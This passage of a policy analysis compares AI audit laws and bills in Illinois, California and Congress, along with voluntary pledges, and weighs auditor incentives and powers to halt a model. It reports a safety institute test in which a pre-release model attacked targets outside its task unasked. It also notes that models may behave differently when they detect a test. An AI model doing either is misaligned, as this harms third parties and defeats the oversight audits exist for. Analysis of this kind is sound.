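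The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Accountants have long-established standards for checking a company's books, but AI safety has no standards as settled, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. An auditor clearly can't own shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether a firm could audit a developer that also buys millions of dollars of consulting from it.

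### What the Illinois audit covers

The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good or the model is safe. Suppose a framework allows the release of a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in up to 5 per cent of attempts. If the developer measures 4 per cent and releases the model, it has complied.

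The audit gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks, since an auditor will find fewer deviations from them. But the audit report must contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. An auditor could use that assessment to criticise a company whose written commitments are too vague to violate.

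The audit covers honesty because the same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and compare them with the public versions, which nobody routinely does in California. The auditor should report any system card that misrepresents the results.

But the audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different part of the Act. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's safety documents without checking whether the developer had reported every required incident to the state, unless the developer's framework promised such reports.

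The auditor's access is also uncertain. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but may forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The Act doesn't mention access to the models or interviews with staff. If a developer's records describe a test badly, the auditor may have no right to rerun it.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions. The developer writes the summary and makes the initial decision about what to redact. The Act entitles the attorney general only to the redacted version. Readers can at least compare the summary with the unredacted parts of the report.

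A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has broken the law before. The Act has no penalty for a careless auditor. The public will have to wait for the first results. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish results until 2029.

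### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that set rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the assessed company pay at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found.

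*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer might still find it worthwhile because, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, though the audit won't settle the case.

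The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general. A registered auditor may not look for a job with a company while auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law mentions only the period of the audit, which would leave an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards with a reason to be lenient.

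### Two federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would apply similar rules across the United States. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues, and it went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

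The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a harder test for "very large" developers, meaning companies that in the past three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the safeguards for its internal and public models were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

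Illinois's law leaves out that question, which is the one the public most wants answered. But nobody knows how to answer it precisely. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, the expected toll is 100 deaths, while at 1 in a million it is one. A verifier can't measure either probability, so one friendly to the developer could easily choose the lower number and approve the model.

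The bill deals with several weaknesses in Illinois's law. The verifier would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings before officials see them. The report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access. Officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad and see the unredacted report on request.

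If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Developers would also have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident would have to be reported even if they caused no harm. One of those three is loss of control of a model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps many of its other losses of control.

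Anthropic has shared a rival draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private text. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but could not order a halt itself. Baker Botts doesn't say who would pay the evaluators.

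### What the states would lose

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would do the same. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the act targets. The Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft, would have restricted state laws for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The FRONTIER Act summary mentions no such limit.

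States could still use their general laws, so California could bring another case like the one against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also choose to enforce the federal Act. But the bill's own rules against false statements are narrower than California's, because they apply to particular documents, while SB 53's ban presumably also covers interviews and blog posts. Under the bill, a developer may not knowingly mislead readers in its launch-day report. The bill also sets fines for false information in a large developer's registration, and for material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer must send the government after each assessment.

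Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticised SB 53 for its lack of verification, has mixed views on the federal bill. In its statement *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, it welcomes some changes from the discussion draft but objects to the pre-emption clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would be stronger with both verification and a whistleblower route, because employees may know what the company didn't show the verifier.

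### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

Companies have also voluntarily promised outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable. A company that ignores it risks only embarrassment, whereas Illinois can fine a developer that never hires an auditor.

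Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could watch a company decide whether to release a model, while an annual auditor may have to reconstruct the decision from documents months later. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's point of view.

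These pledges let the companies set most of the important terms. An evaluator who can see everything but needs permission to publish might improve a company's internal decisions without making its public reports more honest. Outsiders can judge the arrangement once a company names its evaluators, explains what they may see, and states whether they can publish findings it dislikes.

### The auditor's own incentives

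Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all ban fees that depend on an audit's result, though the FRONTIER Act explicitly does so only for its annual compliance audits. The ban doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. The report then costs the auditor an expected $1.2 million in the next year alone, even though this year's fee is fixed. The auditor can't easily find another client of the same size because there are so few frontier developers.

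An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that auditors' honesty can depend heavily on how they are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

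The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. Remeasuring the smoke from a chimney is also much easier than repeating an assessment of a safety framework. But Illinois could copy the payment method fairly easily. From 2027 the state will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the law, and a similar charge could pay auditors the state assigns.

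The FRONTIER Act would rely on licences instead. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to warn developers about problems, and perhaps to warn them about every possible problem. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That might attract more firms to the work, but a careless verifier would have little to lose besides its licence. A federal watchdog would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

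Verifiers would propose their own tests when they applied for a licence, so developers might favour the verifiers with the most lenient tests. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to supply shared methods and other officials to handle licensing and enforcement. Shared methods would also make companies' audits easier to compare.

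The need for access can influence an auditor even when the developer doesn't pay it, as METR's caution about unflattering claims suggests. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to soften what it says about the current one.

A public body doesn't need the developer's money, so it may find it easier to be blunt. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards against hacking switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

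A customer would want to read a result like that before giving an agent access to important software. But the institute published it 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, and the institute still relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. Reassuring results from any outside tester also call for some caution, since models can behave differently when they detect a test.

### Whether an audit needs the power to stop a release

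The table shows who, if anyone, could act on a bad finding by stopping a model.

| Scheme | Status | What outsiders check | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Code and AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The risks of each new model, with exemptions | European Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | Nobody, under this law |
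| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but audits are optional | Depends on the audit | Nobody, under these laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Compliance; for the largest companies, whether safeguards are adequate | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | The developer and its models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Left mainly to the company | Nobody |

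Some people argue that an audit is useless unless somebody can block a release. A company under pressure to launch can read a damning report, publish a redacted copy and sell the model anyway, which would be legal in Illinois if the company's framework permitted the release. An auditor who expects to be ignored also has less reason to risk being frank. For a danger such as a biological weapon, a fine after the event would come too late.

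A published audit still has some use. Customers can learn about risks from it, plaintiffs can cite it in a lawsuit, and the attorney general can use it as a reason to investigate. It can also show legislators that a company's own rules are too weak. These effects are slow, but most of the improvements in safety reporting so far have come from such pressure.

Opponents of a power to block point out that officials can misuse it or make mistakes. Anthropic said that the government's June 2026 order against two of its models gave no specific details of the danger. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Anthropic's draft would go further by requiring a judge's approval and barring every other federal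 agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last clause because of the June order.

Giving outside verifiers the power to halt a product could also make developers less honest. If the product were worth billions of dollars, the verifier would face the same pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic to clear a model, and the developer would have more reason to withhold evidence. Opponents of that power could reasonably conclude that developers would tell more of the truth to a verifier with less power.

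Both federal proposals try to limit this problem by separating the person who reports a danger from the person who decides what to do about it. The verifier would only have to refer the matter to the government, not order a suspension. That probably helps, but everyone involved would know that a referral could lead to a suspension. The Gujarat experiment suggests that stopping developers from choosing their verifiers would be a better protection.

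Both proposals would also allow a model to be stopped only if the danger were imminent and threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause about $1 billion in damage. Weak monitoring, a misleading system card or a missing test would usually not be urgent enough for a verifier to refer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to answer the criticism in writing within 14 days and publish a redacted report within 30, but it could keep selling the model in the meantime.
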